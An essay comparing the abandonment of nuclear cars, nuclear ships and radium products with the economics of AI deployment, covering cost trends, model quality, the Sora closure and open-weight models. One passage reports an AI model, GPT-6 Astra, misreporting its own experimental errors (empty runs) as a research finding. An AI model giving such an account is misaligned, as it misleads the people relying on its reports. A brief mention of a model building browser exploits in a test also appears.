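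In 1958 Ford presented a scale model of the Nucleon, a car with a small reactor behind the passengers. Ford imagined drivers covering about 5,000 miles before a service station exchanged the reactor for a fresh one. The design assumed that somebody would invent a reactor and shield light enough for a car, but nobody has. Six tonnes of lead shielding would weigh about three times as much as a large American car of the 1950s. Ford never built a working Nucleon, so regulators and buyers never had the chance to reject it.

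### What the *Savannah* cost

Weight matters much less at sea, and the first nuclear cargo ship worked well. The United States launched the *Savannah* in 1959 under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme (Hogue, *Achieving Criticality*). The government wanted to show the world a peaceful use of nuclear energy and find out whether such ships were practical. These aims led to an awkward design, with a swimming pool, a veranda and cabins for 60 passengers, but room for only about 8,500 tons of cargo. The ship cost about $47 million, including about $28 million for the reactor and its first fuel.

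Between 1962 and 1965 the *Savannah* toured 55 ports. A shipping company then ran it as an ordinary freighter, leaving the cabins empty because passengers would not have covered the cost of serving them. The government rented the ship to the company for a dollar a year and paid most of the losses. GAO's *Costs of Operating the Nuclear Merchant Ship Savannah*, an audit from 1970, gives the accounts for its third year of commercial service:

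| Item | Thousands of dollars |
|---|---|
| Voyage, port and cargo costs | 3,487 |
| Revenue | −2,738 |
| Company overhead and fees | 271 |
| Nuclear staff on shore | 480 |
| Nuclear servicing yard | 1,509 |
| Crew training | 331 |
| **Net cost to the government** | **3,340** |

Over the first three years, the net cost of the *Savannah* averaged about $2.9 million a year, about $2 million more than the government's subsidy for comparable oil-fired ships on the same route. The servicing yard, the shore staff and the training programme accounted for $1.9 million of the difference. The ship also needed a crew of 67, compared with 46 to 55 on a similar conventional ship.

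Much of this extra cost came from having only one ship. Officials told GAO that the yard could easily have serviced ten. If ten ships had shared the yard and shore staff at the same total cost, the extra cost per ship would have fallen from about $2 million to about $0.6 million a year. But no company wanted to order a second ship while the first looked so expensive, so the costs of the yard and staff were never spread over more ships.

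The comparison also understates the *Savannah*'s costs. GAO left out its nuclear fuel and the ship's loss in value, whereas the owner of an oil-fired ship had to pay for both fuel and the vessel. At the oil prices of the 1960s, even a fleet of ten would probably have lost money. The government withdrew the ship in the early 1970s.

West Germany's *Otto Hahn*, which had none of the *Savannah*'s showpiece features, supports this reading. The ore carrier and research ship ran on nuclear power from 1968 to 1979 and covered about 650,000 nautical miles without serious technical trouble, but its operators found the reactor too expensive and later replaced it with diesel engines.

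### Crews and ports

A labor dispute was one of several problems besides fuel and maintenance that added to the expense of the *Savannah*. The ship's engineers had trained longer than its deck officers and were paid more. The deck officers objected because they customarily earned more than engineers, and an arbitrator agreed with them. In 1963 the engineers shut down the reactor and stopped work. The government replaced the operating company and trained a new crew, and the ship missed about a year of sailing. The dispute was about status and wages, not radiation, but it arose because a nuclear ship needed specialists who did not fit the existing pay scales.

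Port access was a greater obstacle. A cargo ship makes money by going wherever there is cargo, so each port that refuses it reduces its revenue, and even a small chance of refusal at each port adds up over a long route. The *Savannah* and the *Otto Hahn* gained access to dozens of ports, but only after their governments had negotiated terms with the host countries.

Local fishermen blockaded Japan's nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* in its home port before its first nuclear trial, because they raised scallops in the bay and feared for their catch. The ship left during a storm in August 1974. Days later, with the reactor running at very low power, radiation escaped through a flaw in the shield. The leak injured nobody, but the fishermen kept the ship from returning for about fifty days, until the government promised to pay compensation and move the ship elsewhere. It did not run on nuclear power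 again until 1990. It retired in 1992, after completing its sea trials, and never carried commercial cargo.

The Soviet Union's *Sevmorput*, which entered service in 1988, met similar resistance. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, several ports in the Soviet Far East refused to admit it, although the state owned both the ship and the ports. It spent most of its working life in the Arctic, lay idle from 2007, and returned to service in 2016 after a refit.

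Fishermen who feared contamination kept the Japanese government from operating the *Mutsu* for many years. Such opposition does not explain why commercial owners did not order nuclear ships. The *Savannah* had gained entry to many ports and still lost money.

### Who would pay for an accident at sea

In 1962 diplomats in Brussels tried to replace bargaining over each visit with a single set of rules. Their Convention on the Liability of Operators of Nuclear Ships would have made the operator pay for nuclear damage even if it had not been careless. All claims would have gone to the operator, so victims would not have had to work out whether the shipyard, the reactor's manufacturer or the crew was at fault. The convention capped these claims at 1.5 billion gold francs per accident, then worth about $100 million. To protect victims if the operator and its insurers could not pay, the country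 that had licensed the ship would have had to cover the shortfall up to the cap.

The convention never came into force because it required ratification by at least one country that licensed nuclear ships, and none ratified it. It also covered warships, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept. Governments continued to settle liability through separate agreements with the countries their ships visited.

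The United States could offer its own money in these negotiations. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a company running a civilian reactor had to buy as much insurance as private insurers would sell, which was then $60 million. The government promised a further $500 million, and the law capped total liability at $560 million. In 1958 Congress extended the government's promise to cover the *Savannah*, including accidents abroad.

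Under this arrangement, victims of a $2 billion accident could have claimed at most $560 million between them, and the operator would have paid little more than its insurance premiums. Taxpayers and victims would have borne the rest. The government wanted the *Savannah* to sail and had removed most of its operator's financial risk, so liability did not stop the ship. A private owner without such a guarantee would have been in a much weaker position.

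Ordinary marine insurance was easy to obtain. GAO found that claims on the *Savannah* had been so small relative to the premiums that the government would save money by insuring the ship itself. The Maritime Administration, the agency responsible for the ship, agreed to do so from mid-1970. It added that the *Savannah* had shown commercial insurers were willing to provide this kind of cover for nuclear merchant ships.

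### Why submarines and icebreakers kept their reactors

A diesel-electric submarine must regularly surface, or raise a tube above the water, to get air for the engines that recharge its batteries. A reactor needs no air, so the American submarine *Nautilus*, which first sailed on nuclear power in 1955, could stay submerged for weeks and travel fast the whole time. No other power source offered that combination, and navies were willing to pay heavily for it. Reactors also allowed submarines carrying nuclear missiles to stay hidden for months, which helped make nuclear-powered aircraft unnecessary.

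Icebreakers need a lot of power for long periods, in waters with few places to refuel. The Soviet Union put the first nuclear icebreaker, the *Lenin*, into service in 1959, and Russia still builds them. An aircraft carrier gains less from a reactor, because tankers can refuel it at sea, but it can sail fast for long distances and use the space saved for aviation fuel and weapons. For smaller surface warships, the US Navy eventually decided that the benefits did not justify the expense. It built nine nuclear-powered cruisers and retired them all by 1999, but kept its nuclear submarines and carriers. Since the same navy operated the cruisers under the same safety rules, the most likely explanation is that gas turbines were an adequate substitute on a cruiser but not on a submarine.

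Military and state-owned vessels also avoid some of the obstacles that merchant ships face. A navy can use its own bases, train its own specialists and insure itself, and it doesn't have to make a profit. However, New Zealand has barred nuclear-powered ships from its ports since the 1980s. The ban has kept American submarines out, but the United States still builds them.

### Russia's nuclear-powered missile

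The American programme for crewed aircraft had an uncrewed counterpart, Project Pluto, a planned low-flying supersonic missile powered by a nuclear reactor. In 1964 engineers ran the reactor on the ground for five minutes at 513 megawatts, about half the output of a large power station. According to Scientific American's *Here’s How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works*, the United States dropped the project as too risky to be worthwhile. Ballistic missiles could already reach the same targets without spreading radiation along the way.

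Russia has revived the idea with its Burevestnik cruise missile. Boyd (2025), in *Nuclear-powered missiles*, reported the Russian military's claim that the missile had flown 8,700 miles in 15 hours in October 2025. Jake Hecla and R. Scott Kemp, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later estimated its size from Russian videos by comparing it with objects in the factory, such as a desk and a fire extinguisher. According to TWZ, a defence news site, they put it at about 9.5 metres long with a wingspan of 5.6 metres. Hecla and Kemp calculated that a missile of this shape must fly at about 575 miles an hour to stay up, which is close to the average of 580 implied by the Russian figures.

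Hecla and Kemp concluded that the missile almost certainly uses a direct-cycle engine. NPR notes that if they are right, the October test was the first flight of any nuclear-powered aircraft. Their model also implies that the missile releases radioactive material as it flies. Hecla called the weapon possible, "but wildly expensive and very dangerous".

Several things had changed since 1961. A missile has no crew, so it does not need the American bomber's heavy shield. Russia can test it over the Arctic, far from most people, and its government has accepted a risk to those who live or work there. Russia also has a new reason to want the weapon. When President Putin announced the missile in 2018, he presented it as an answer to American missile defences, which might one day stop ballistic missiles. Ballistic missiles had made nuclear flight unnecessary in 1961. If Russia's leaders now doubt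 them, an old and unattractive design becomes more valuable.

Burevestnik is still in testing. In August 2026, The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* reported that a second aircraft equipped to track missile flights had arrived at the test site on Novaya Zemlya. One analyst took this as a possible sign of another launch. A successful test would not show that the missile will be reliable enough for regular service, or that Russia will want many of them.

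### New plans for nuclear cargo ships

Commercial interest in nuclear ships has also returned, mainly because shipping companies want to cut carbon emissions. The largest plan is American. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Plan Advances for 50-Ship Nuclear-Powered Merchant Fleet*, the British company Core Power signed a seven-year agreement with the US Maritime Administration in August 2026 to build 50 nuclear-powered gas tankers and container ships. Each would cost $700 million, against $250 million for a conventional ship of the same size. Core Power expects its ships to travel faster and spend more time at sea, and estimates that a conventional fleet would need 66% more tonnage to carry the same cargo.

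If that estimate is right, a $700 million nuclear ship replaces conventional ships worth $415 million, and fuel savings have to cover the remaining $285 million. Ship & Bunker listed an average price of about $840 a tonne for low-sulphur ship fuel at 20 major ports alongside its article *LR Approves Rules to Support Nuclear Power Integration in Shipping* (2026). At that price, and with 8% interest over 25 years, the nuclear ship would have to save about 32,000 tonnes of fuel a year. Some of the largest container ships burn that much, so the plan could pay on the busiest routes. But the calculation leaves out reactor fuel, specialist crews, nuclear insurance and dismantling the reactor. If the price of ship fuel halved, the required saving would double to 64,000 tonnes a year.

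Other projects are at an earlier stage. In June and July 2026, classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and check designs against them, approved three nuclear concepts in principle: a South Korean container ship, a car carrier and a reactor designed by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Morgan (2026) explains in *Nuclear Ships Just Cleared Three Design Reviews* that this approval means only that an early concept looks technically feasible. None of the three projects had a construction contract, a start date or a country ready to license the ship. In June the Chinese state-owned shipyard Jiangnan also announced a nuclear container ship, which would be among the largest container ships of any kind.

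Rules for nuclear-powered ships are changing faster than the ships themselves. *Lloyd's Register approves new rules for nuclear for maritime* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the British classification society approved rules in November 2026 for assessing nuclear-powered ships and offshore units. The rules cover all types of vessel and do not require a particular kind of reactor. *Nuclear shipping a step closer* (Strong, 2026) described how governments and companies are developing frameworks for commercial nuclear ships, and the International Atomic Energy Agency is working on international safety and security standards through a project called ATLAS.

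Many of the old obstacles remain. Arsenio Dominguez, who heads the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, said in June 2026 that the agency needed to revise its 1981 safety code for nuclear ships. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear can play its part in decarbonising shipping, says IMO chief* (2026), he also named seafarers' training, liability and public perception as problems to solve. He hoped that ports would come to accept nuclear ships as they had ships powered by liquefied natural gas, which many had at first resisted. The comparison is optimistic, because a nuclear accident, unlike a gas explosion, could contaminate a harbour for years.

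To avoid some of these obstacles, Core Power sought in February 2026 to station a floating nuclear power plant at a US military-owned port, where simpler rules apply and the navy has long experience with reactors, according to The Maritime Executive. This might speed up a first project, but a container ship would still have to visit civilian ports, often in other countries.

### How long a refusal based on cost lasts

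A decision not to deploy a technology because of its cost lasts only while the price, the alternatives and the backer's needs stay roughly the same. Nuclear flight returned when a government found a use for it that did not require protecting a crew. Nuclear shipping is attracting money again because companies expect to need a replacement for oil. Neither revival required repealing a ban. By contrast, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in space would still rule out Project Orion, an American plan to propel spacecraft with nuclear bombs, however cheap it became.

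A change in cost does not automatically bring a technology back. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, soon after the *Savannah* stopped sailing, yet shipping companies did not turn to reactors. They would have had to pay for new ships and servicing yards, train crews, and negotiate over ports and liability, on the assumption that oil would stay expensive for decades. By the late 1980s, oil was much cheaper again. Such delays can make an abandoned technology look permanently rejected. The present plans will test whether nuclear shipping was, because they offer shipowners a stronger reason to accept the expense than the *Savannah* did.

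## Cost and substitutes as limits on AI

Nuclear cargo ships stayed expensive partly because nobody built enough of them to spread the cost. AI is also too expensive for many uses, but the cost of running a model is falling very fast, so a use that is too expensive today may be worth paying for in a year or two. For other uses, the model's work is not good enough, and a lower price helps much less.

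### How fast the price falls

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

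At that rate, a task that costs $100 today will cost about $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two. A system that is 50 times too expensive will break even after

log 50 / log 13 ≈ 1.5 years, or about 18 months.

The rate is not constant, however. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated a fall of 5 to 10-fold a year. The choice of rate makes a large difference to uses that are far from paying:

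| Yearly fall in cost | Months to break even if 10 times too expensive | 50 times | 500 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 17 | 29 | 46 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| 13-fold | 11 | 18 | 29 |

Even on the slowest of these estimates, price alone would hold back few uses for more than four years.

These figures track the price of reaching a fixed score. Someone who always buys the newest model may save nothing, because newer systems often use much more computation per task, for example by reasoning longer or trying several approaches. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks already do not justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model. They expect the gap between valuable and ordinary uses to widen. In that case, cheaper and weaker models would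 do most routine work, and the best ones would be used in fields such as chip design and finance.

Computation is also only part of the cost of finishing a job. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business must also pay for failed attempts, for software to check the results, and for a person to approve them. Suppose the model costs $100 per job and the person's time costs $20. As the model gets cheaper, the total falls from $120 to $27.70 in the first year, but only to $20.59 in the second. If another way of doing the job costs $15, AI never becomes cheaper, however far the price of computation falls.

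### Work that is not good enough

Most benchmark questions are easy to grade, but most jobs require judgement about what to do and when the result is good enough. To measure the difference, Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks.

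An average of 65% does not mean that a model does 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, limited answer length so tightly that 22% of its test runs returned nothing. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Before correcting the error, an employer would need someone who understands the experiment to notice it.

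Other tests also show a large gap. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. SemiAnalysis designed its own test, GDPx, around the work where it expects AI to be most valuable. The best model scored 12% when Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced the test in November in *GDPx*.

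A model does not have to be perfect before it is worth using, though. Suppose a person needs five hours to do a job and one hour to judge whether an AI's version is acceptable. If the AI succeeds with probability s, and the person otherwise starts again from scratch, the expected time is

1 + 5(1 − s) hours.

If a task takes a person five hours and judging the AI's attempt takes one, trying the AI first saves time only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. At the 15.8% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, trying the AI first would take 5.2 hours on average, so it would waste time even if the AI were free. At a 40% success rate, it would take four hours on average. But if judging the work took three hours instead of one, the AI would have to succeed more than 60% of the time to save any. Companies can therefore use AI earliest where mistakes are easy to spot, as in code that can be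 checked with tests.

It is harder to predict how long poor quality will hold AI back, because quality has improved less evenly than price. Fable 5.1 scored 65% on Epoch AI's tasks in October. Its successor scored 17 points higher a few weeks later, but OpenAI's new model did no better than its old one. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task. AI had earlier failed every task that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over from his own job, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

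### AI products that companies withdrew

The clearest recent case of a company dropping a working AI product is Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI launched a social video app based on Sora in autumn 2025, and the app reached the top of Apple's download chart. In March 2026, the company announced that it would close Sora. The Decoder reported that the app would shut in April and outside developers would lose access in September.

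Sora was expensive to run and was losing users. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* put its losses at roughly $1 million a day and reported that daily users had peaked at about a million before falling by more than half. Sacra's investor research report *Why Sora failed* puts the cost much higher, at $15 million a day, and estimates that a ten-second clip cost about $1.30 to make. At that price, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, or more than 20 for each of half a million users, while $1 million would pay for one or two each. The lower figure therefore seems more plausible for Sora's last months.

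OpenAI attributed the closure to a "disciplined focus" on where it used its computing capacity, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026). News reports agree with this explanation. Anthropic was winning programmers and business customers from OpenAI, which moved Sora's chips to a new model for coding and office work. In the formula used earlier, the main change was a rise in A, the value of the best other use of the same resources. ARY News' *OpenAI Sora shutdown driven by massive costs and declining usage* reports that OpenAI closed Sora even though Disney had committed $1 billion to a partnership around it, and that Disney learned of the closure less than an hour beforehand.

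OpenAI's closure of Sora was abandonment rather than restraint, although critics had objected to the app's realistic fake videos. The day before the news broke, OpenAI published a post about using Sora safely and promised stricter protections for videos of children and teenagers. A company planning to close a product because of its dangers would have had little reason to do that. In the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, Sam Gregory of Witness, a non-profit that campaigns against deceptive AI, complains that things seem to change only for business reasons and not because of real harm. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, suggests that OpenAI closed Sora because such apps are addictive, but the summary gives Sora's use of computing power as the reason.

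Also, only OpenAI abandoned video generation, while xAI and Google continued. TecStudio's *OpenAI encerra Sora enquanto Kling avança em plano de IPO* (2026) reported in November that the Chinese video generator Kling had increased its revenue and that its owner was preparing a possible stock market listing. By then, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* had reported that OpenAI might return to video generation.

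Yupp.ai, a start-up that let the public compare AI models, closed because its users did not need the product enough. It had used $33 million from investors to grow and had attracted 1.3 million users in less than a year. According to Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, an article on the closure of AI apps, Yupp.ai's founders said that ratings of chat answers mattered less as people moved to agents that use tools and remember earlier work. In May Google closed Project Mariner, an experimental agent that operated a web browser, and moved its abilities into larger products.

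Better AI was the substitute in both of these cases. The same article describes how Jasper, a start-up once worth $1.5 billion, sold AI-written marketing copy until ChatGPT offered much the same thing. When one AI product replaces another, the losing company may close, but AI spreads further. Missiles, by contrast, replaced nuclear-powered aircraft altogether.

### Large investments and thin cash flow

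A fall in investment could affect the whole industry at once. The plans listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) add up to about $740 billion of capital spending this year by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. By late October 2026, those four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, mostly on data centres, equipment and energy, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI, so it isn't comparable to a single year's income. But Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on operations and investment than their businesses brought in. Companies in that position must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building, and investors could stop supplying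 the money.

Deployment would then slow, because AI companies already have too little capacity. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for that subscription, although it had expanded its computing capacity 9.5-fold since 2023. The leading companies also rely on continued growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its growth at 4-fold a year. Without new capacity, companies would drop the uses that earn least per chip, as OpenAI did with Sora.

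AI companies might also raise prices. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that investors have been paying for part of the fall in cost, because the companies sell at a loss. But if prices doubled once and then resumed falling 13-fold a year, customers would wait only about three months longer for any given price. A lasting slowdown in the price decline would matter much more.

Money already spent has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. An owner who wants to recover the $38 billion over five years at 8% interest needs revenue of about

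$9.5 billion + $0.9 billion = $10.4 billion a year.

Nobody would build the data centre for less, but once it exists, the owner is better off keeping it open as long as it earns more than $0.9 billion, even if revenue falls 90% short of the plan. A tenant with a long lease is in a similar position because it owes the rent either way. The *Savannah*, by contrast, could not cover even its running costs, so the government saved money by laying it up.

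A crash could therefore stop new construction while existing data centres kept running and sold their capacity cheaply. Their owners would want to keep the chips in use, but would not need any particular product to do it. This makes it easier to withdraw one dangerous use of AI than to cut total AI use, provided another use pays nearly as well.

### Four features of past restraint

In his work on past technologies, Maas identified features that seem to have helped a single government or company hold back without an agreement with others: a distant and uncertain payoff, nothing profitable to sell along the way, control of the technology by one institution, and public dislike of it. In 2022, he judged that AI lacked these features or had them only weakly.

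**A distant payoff** could explain why the nuclear-powered bomber never flew. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they develop the next. They have kept going even though it is uncertain whether their revenue will ever repay the investment. Some AI projects are more like the bomber. OpenAI, for example, reassigned the Sora team to simulating the physical world for robots, and it could drop that work without losing current customers.

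AI also has **profitable intermediate products**, at least in the sense that customers pay a lot for them. Epoch AI estimates annual revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public firms. These figures are revenue, not profit, and both companies spend enormous sums on computing. Still, if a government asked either one to stop, the company would have to give up a large existing business, whereas General Electric had no commercial nuclear aircraft business to lose.

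No single owner controls frontier AI, whereas Kennedy could end the American nuclear aircraft because his government was its only customer. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with one from Google close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The hardware is more concentrated, at least by country. *The Epoch Brief* also reports that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which is one reason governments try to control chips.

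The evidence on public aversion is mixed. People protest against data centres, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. Someone who distrusts AI companies may still use a chatbot at work, much as people who oppose oil companies still drive cars. This kind of dislike can win votes for regulation without reducing the industry's revenue.

Of the features Maas lists, a distant payoff and the lack of anything to sell mainly help to explain why technologies are abandoned. AI earns money, so companies are unlikely to drop it for lack of a return. Whether a government could make them withhold a profitable but dangerous use depends more on the number of owners and the strength of public feeling.

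### What copying does to one company's refusal

Having many owners matters especially for software. A second *Savannah* would have needed its own hull and reactor, but a company or hobbyist can copy a trained AI model for almost nothing, though they still need chips to run it. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, it has no practical way to recall them, so it cannot end the model's use by switching off its own servers, as OpenAI could with Sora.

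Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about as well as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Smaller models that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

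Such models can already do harm. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by analyzing security patches that had not yet reached users. If a leading company refuses to sell a model with this ability, attackers can use GLM 5.3 instead.

The company may also lose customers by refusing. A free model can lower the value of holding back, just as a rival's deployment did in the earlier example. It also reduces what the developer would earn by deploying, since customers will not pay much for something they can get for free. The developer earns most from what free models cannot yet do, so it has a reason to release new capabilities quickly.

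Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies' models are also becoming cheaper at every level of performance. That is a good reason to expect these companies to keep their ordinary customers. It is less reassuring about dangerous uses, because people they turn away cannot benefit from their low prices.

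A refusal by one company can still delay the spread of a capability. If open-weight developers stay six or seven months behind, withholding a model that finds software flaws gives defenders roughly that long to use it privately and fix the flaws it finds. The delay might be longer if the company kept the model entirely to itself, since competitors often learn by studying the outputs of models on sale. It might be much shorter if another leading company released an equally capable model the following week.

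## Injury, lawsuits and consumer law: radium products

Liability had little effect on nuclear ships, because governments promised to cover most of the cost of an accident. Companies that sold radium products had no such protection. Injured workers sued them, and newspapers around the world reported the cases, but manufacturers kept using radium paint for more than twenty years after the last famous case. Radium tonics disappeared much sooner, but the best-known brand seems to have left the market before any authority ordered its maker to stop selling it.

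### How radium damages the body

Radium is chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds some of it into bone. There it gives off alpha particles, which travel less than a tenth of a millimetre through tissue but badly damage the cells they hit. Radium-226, the main isotope, has a half-life of 1,600 years, so it irradiates the bone for the rest of a person's life.

Rowland (1994), in his review *Radium in Humans*, describes American studies of about 2,400 people whose radium content scientists had measured. About a fifth of the radium that a person swallows reaches the blood. Among hospital patients whom doctors had injected with radium, the share still in the body after t days was about

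0.54 × t^−0.52.

By this formula, 9% of the radium remains in the body after a month, 2.5% after a year and 0.5% after 25 years.

A woman who absorbs less than 100 microcuries of radium into her blood (the radioactivity of 100 micrograms of radium-226) has a very low chance of bone cancer. Above that level, the risk grows with the square or cube of the amount, so doubling the radium makes cancer four to eight times as likely. At 1,000 microcuries, she has a 30–50% chance of developing cancer of the bones or head, which can appear from five to more than fifty years later.

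Harrison Martland, the medical examiner of Essex County, New Jersey, found that radium harmed workers in two ways. Some developed severe anaemia and decaying jawbones, mostly within five to ten years of starting work. Others stayed healthy for years after leaving, then developed broken bones and bone cancer. Their doctors, who had never seen radium poisoning, diagnosed syphilis, rheumatism or phosphorus poisoning. Most people who took in radium never became ill, which made its connection to these illnesses even harder to see.

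### Painting dials

Radium makes zinc sulphide glow, and from about 1913 American manufacturers mixed the two into a paint for watches and instruments. The largest dial-painting plants belonged to the US Radium Corporation in Orange, New Jersey, and the Radium Dial Company in Ottawa, Illinois. *The New Jersey Radium Dial Workers and the Dynamics of Occupational Disease* (DeVille and Steiner, 1997) reports that more than 800 women worked at Orange between 1917 and 1923. They earned two or three cents a dial and painted about 200 a day.

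The numerals were so fine that the painters shaped their brushes to a point with their lips, and swallowed some paint each time. The family of one painter, Irene La Porte, who died of bone cancer in 1931, estimated that she had swallowed between 1,300 and 5,200 micrograms of radium in a year and a half. If a fifth of it reached her blood, she absorbed 260 to 1,040 micrograms. The judge in her case, *La Porte v. United States Radium Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1935), thought the true amount was smaller.

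Painters could have done the work without using their lips. Those who worked on metal or enamel dials often used a metal stylus and oil-based paint. Marie Curie said that French workers used small sticks with cotton wadding (Kovarik and Neuzil, 1996, *Radium girls*).

In 1924 a dentist, Theodor Blum, published the first description of "radium jaw". US Radium had hired Cecil Drinker of Harvard to investigate, and that June he told the company that radium was the probable cause. The company kept his report from the public for about a year while its officials claimed that the report cleared the plant. In 1925 Martland established the danger by detecting radiation from living painters and finding radon, a radioactive gas that radium produces, in their breath.

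US Radium also relied on Frederick Flinn, a Columbia University scientist without a medical degree. He examined former painters and told them they were healthy. In 1926 he published a paper concluding that dial painting was not hazardous, but he changed his mind within two years. The company also argued that other plants had no cases. But from 1919 it had added mesothorium, or radium-228, to make its paint cheaper. Half of this isotope decays in under six years, so it delivers its radiation much faster than ordinary radium, and the workers at Orange fell ill sooner than those elsewhere.

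The painters got more help from the Consumers' League, a reform organization run mainly by women. According to a review on the Marxists Internet Archive, Claudia Clark's history *Radium Girls* describes how the painters and the League worked together to make the companies take responsibility and the government regulate workers' health.

### The New Jersey suits

New Jersey gave an injured person two years to sue. Most of the painters had left the company long before they fell ill, so many lawyers refused their cases. The state's workers' compensation scheme did not help them either, because it covered only nine listed diseases. In 1926 legislators added radium necrosis, the decay of bone that radium causes, but only for future cases. A worker who died of radium poisoning without such decay still did not qualify.

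US Radium settled three early suits in 1926, paying $9,000 to a woman who was still alive and $3,000 and $1,000 to the families of two who had died. On 18 May 1927, Raymond Berry sued on behalf of Grace Fryer, who had spent two years looking for a lawyer. Katherine Schaub, Edna Hussman, Quinta McDonald and Albina Larice joined the case, and each woman claimed $250,000. Berry argued that the two-year limit for filing suit should run from the date the women learned what had made them ill, because the company had misled them about it.

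Hearings began in January 1928. In April the judge adjourned the case until September because some of the company's witnesses would be away. Doctors expected the women to die soon, and many newspapers criticized the delay (Library of Congress, 2019). The New York World, edited by Walter Lippmann, called the delay a "damnable travesty of justice". The court moved the trial up to June.

The women accepted a settlement on 4 June, a few days before the trial was due to start. Each received $10,000, plus $600 a year for life. US Radium also agreed to pay their medical bills, including up to $7,500 for past treatment, and $4,500 in legal costs. Berry and his colleagues received $15,000. The women's lump sums came to $50,000, or 4% of what they had claimed.

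Kovarik and Neuzil give the press much of the credit for the settlement. DeVille and Steiner agree that the company feared bad publicity, but add that settling also avoided a ruling for the women, which could have opened the way to many more claims. By paying these five, US Radium could wait for a weaker case to test the time limit. In 1930, to settle another case, it paid the painter Mae Canfield $3,500 and her husband $1,000. It also paid Berry $4,000 on condition that he never help anyone else sue the company. Other lawyers who asked for his help had to start without his evidence.

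The test case was La Porte's (13 F. Supp. 263). She had last worked for US Radium in 1920, so her right to sue would normally have expired in 1922, before anyone had identified the disease. Her husband could avoid the time limit only by proving fraud. In December 1935 the judge ruled that the company had not known of the danger before 1924, so it could not have concealed it from her while she worked there. DeVille and Steiner cite contrary evidence. Sabin von Sochocky, who invented the paint and helped found the company, had told Berry that he knew the work was injuring the women and that colleagues had blocked his attempts to make it safer. But he died of radiation poisoning in 1928, before he could testify. DeVille and Steiner found no settlements or suits from the Orange plant after the La Porte ruling.

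*Radiation Injuries*, a later article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that ordinary time limits for suing are unfair to people whose injuries take many years to appear, but that allowing thirty years for every claim would place unrealistic burdens on defendants. Many American courts now count the time limit from when a victim discovers the injury, or reasonably should have.

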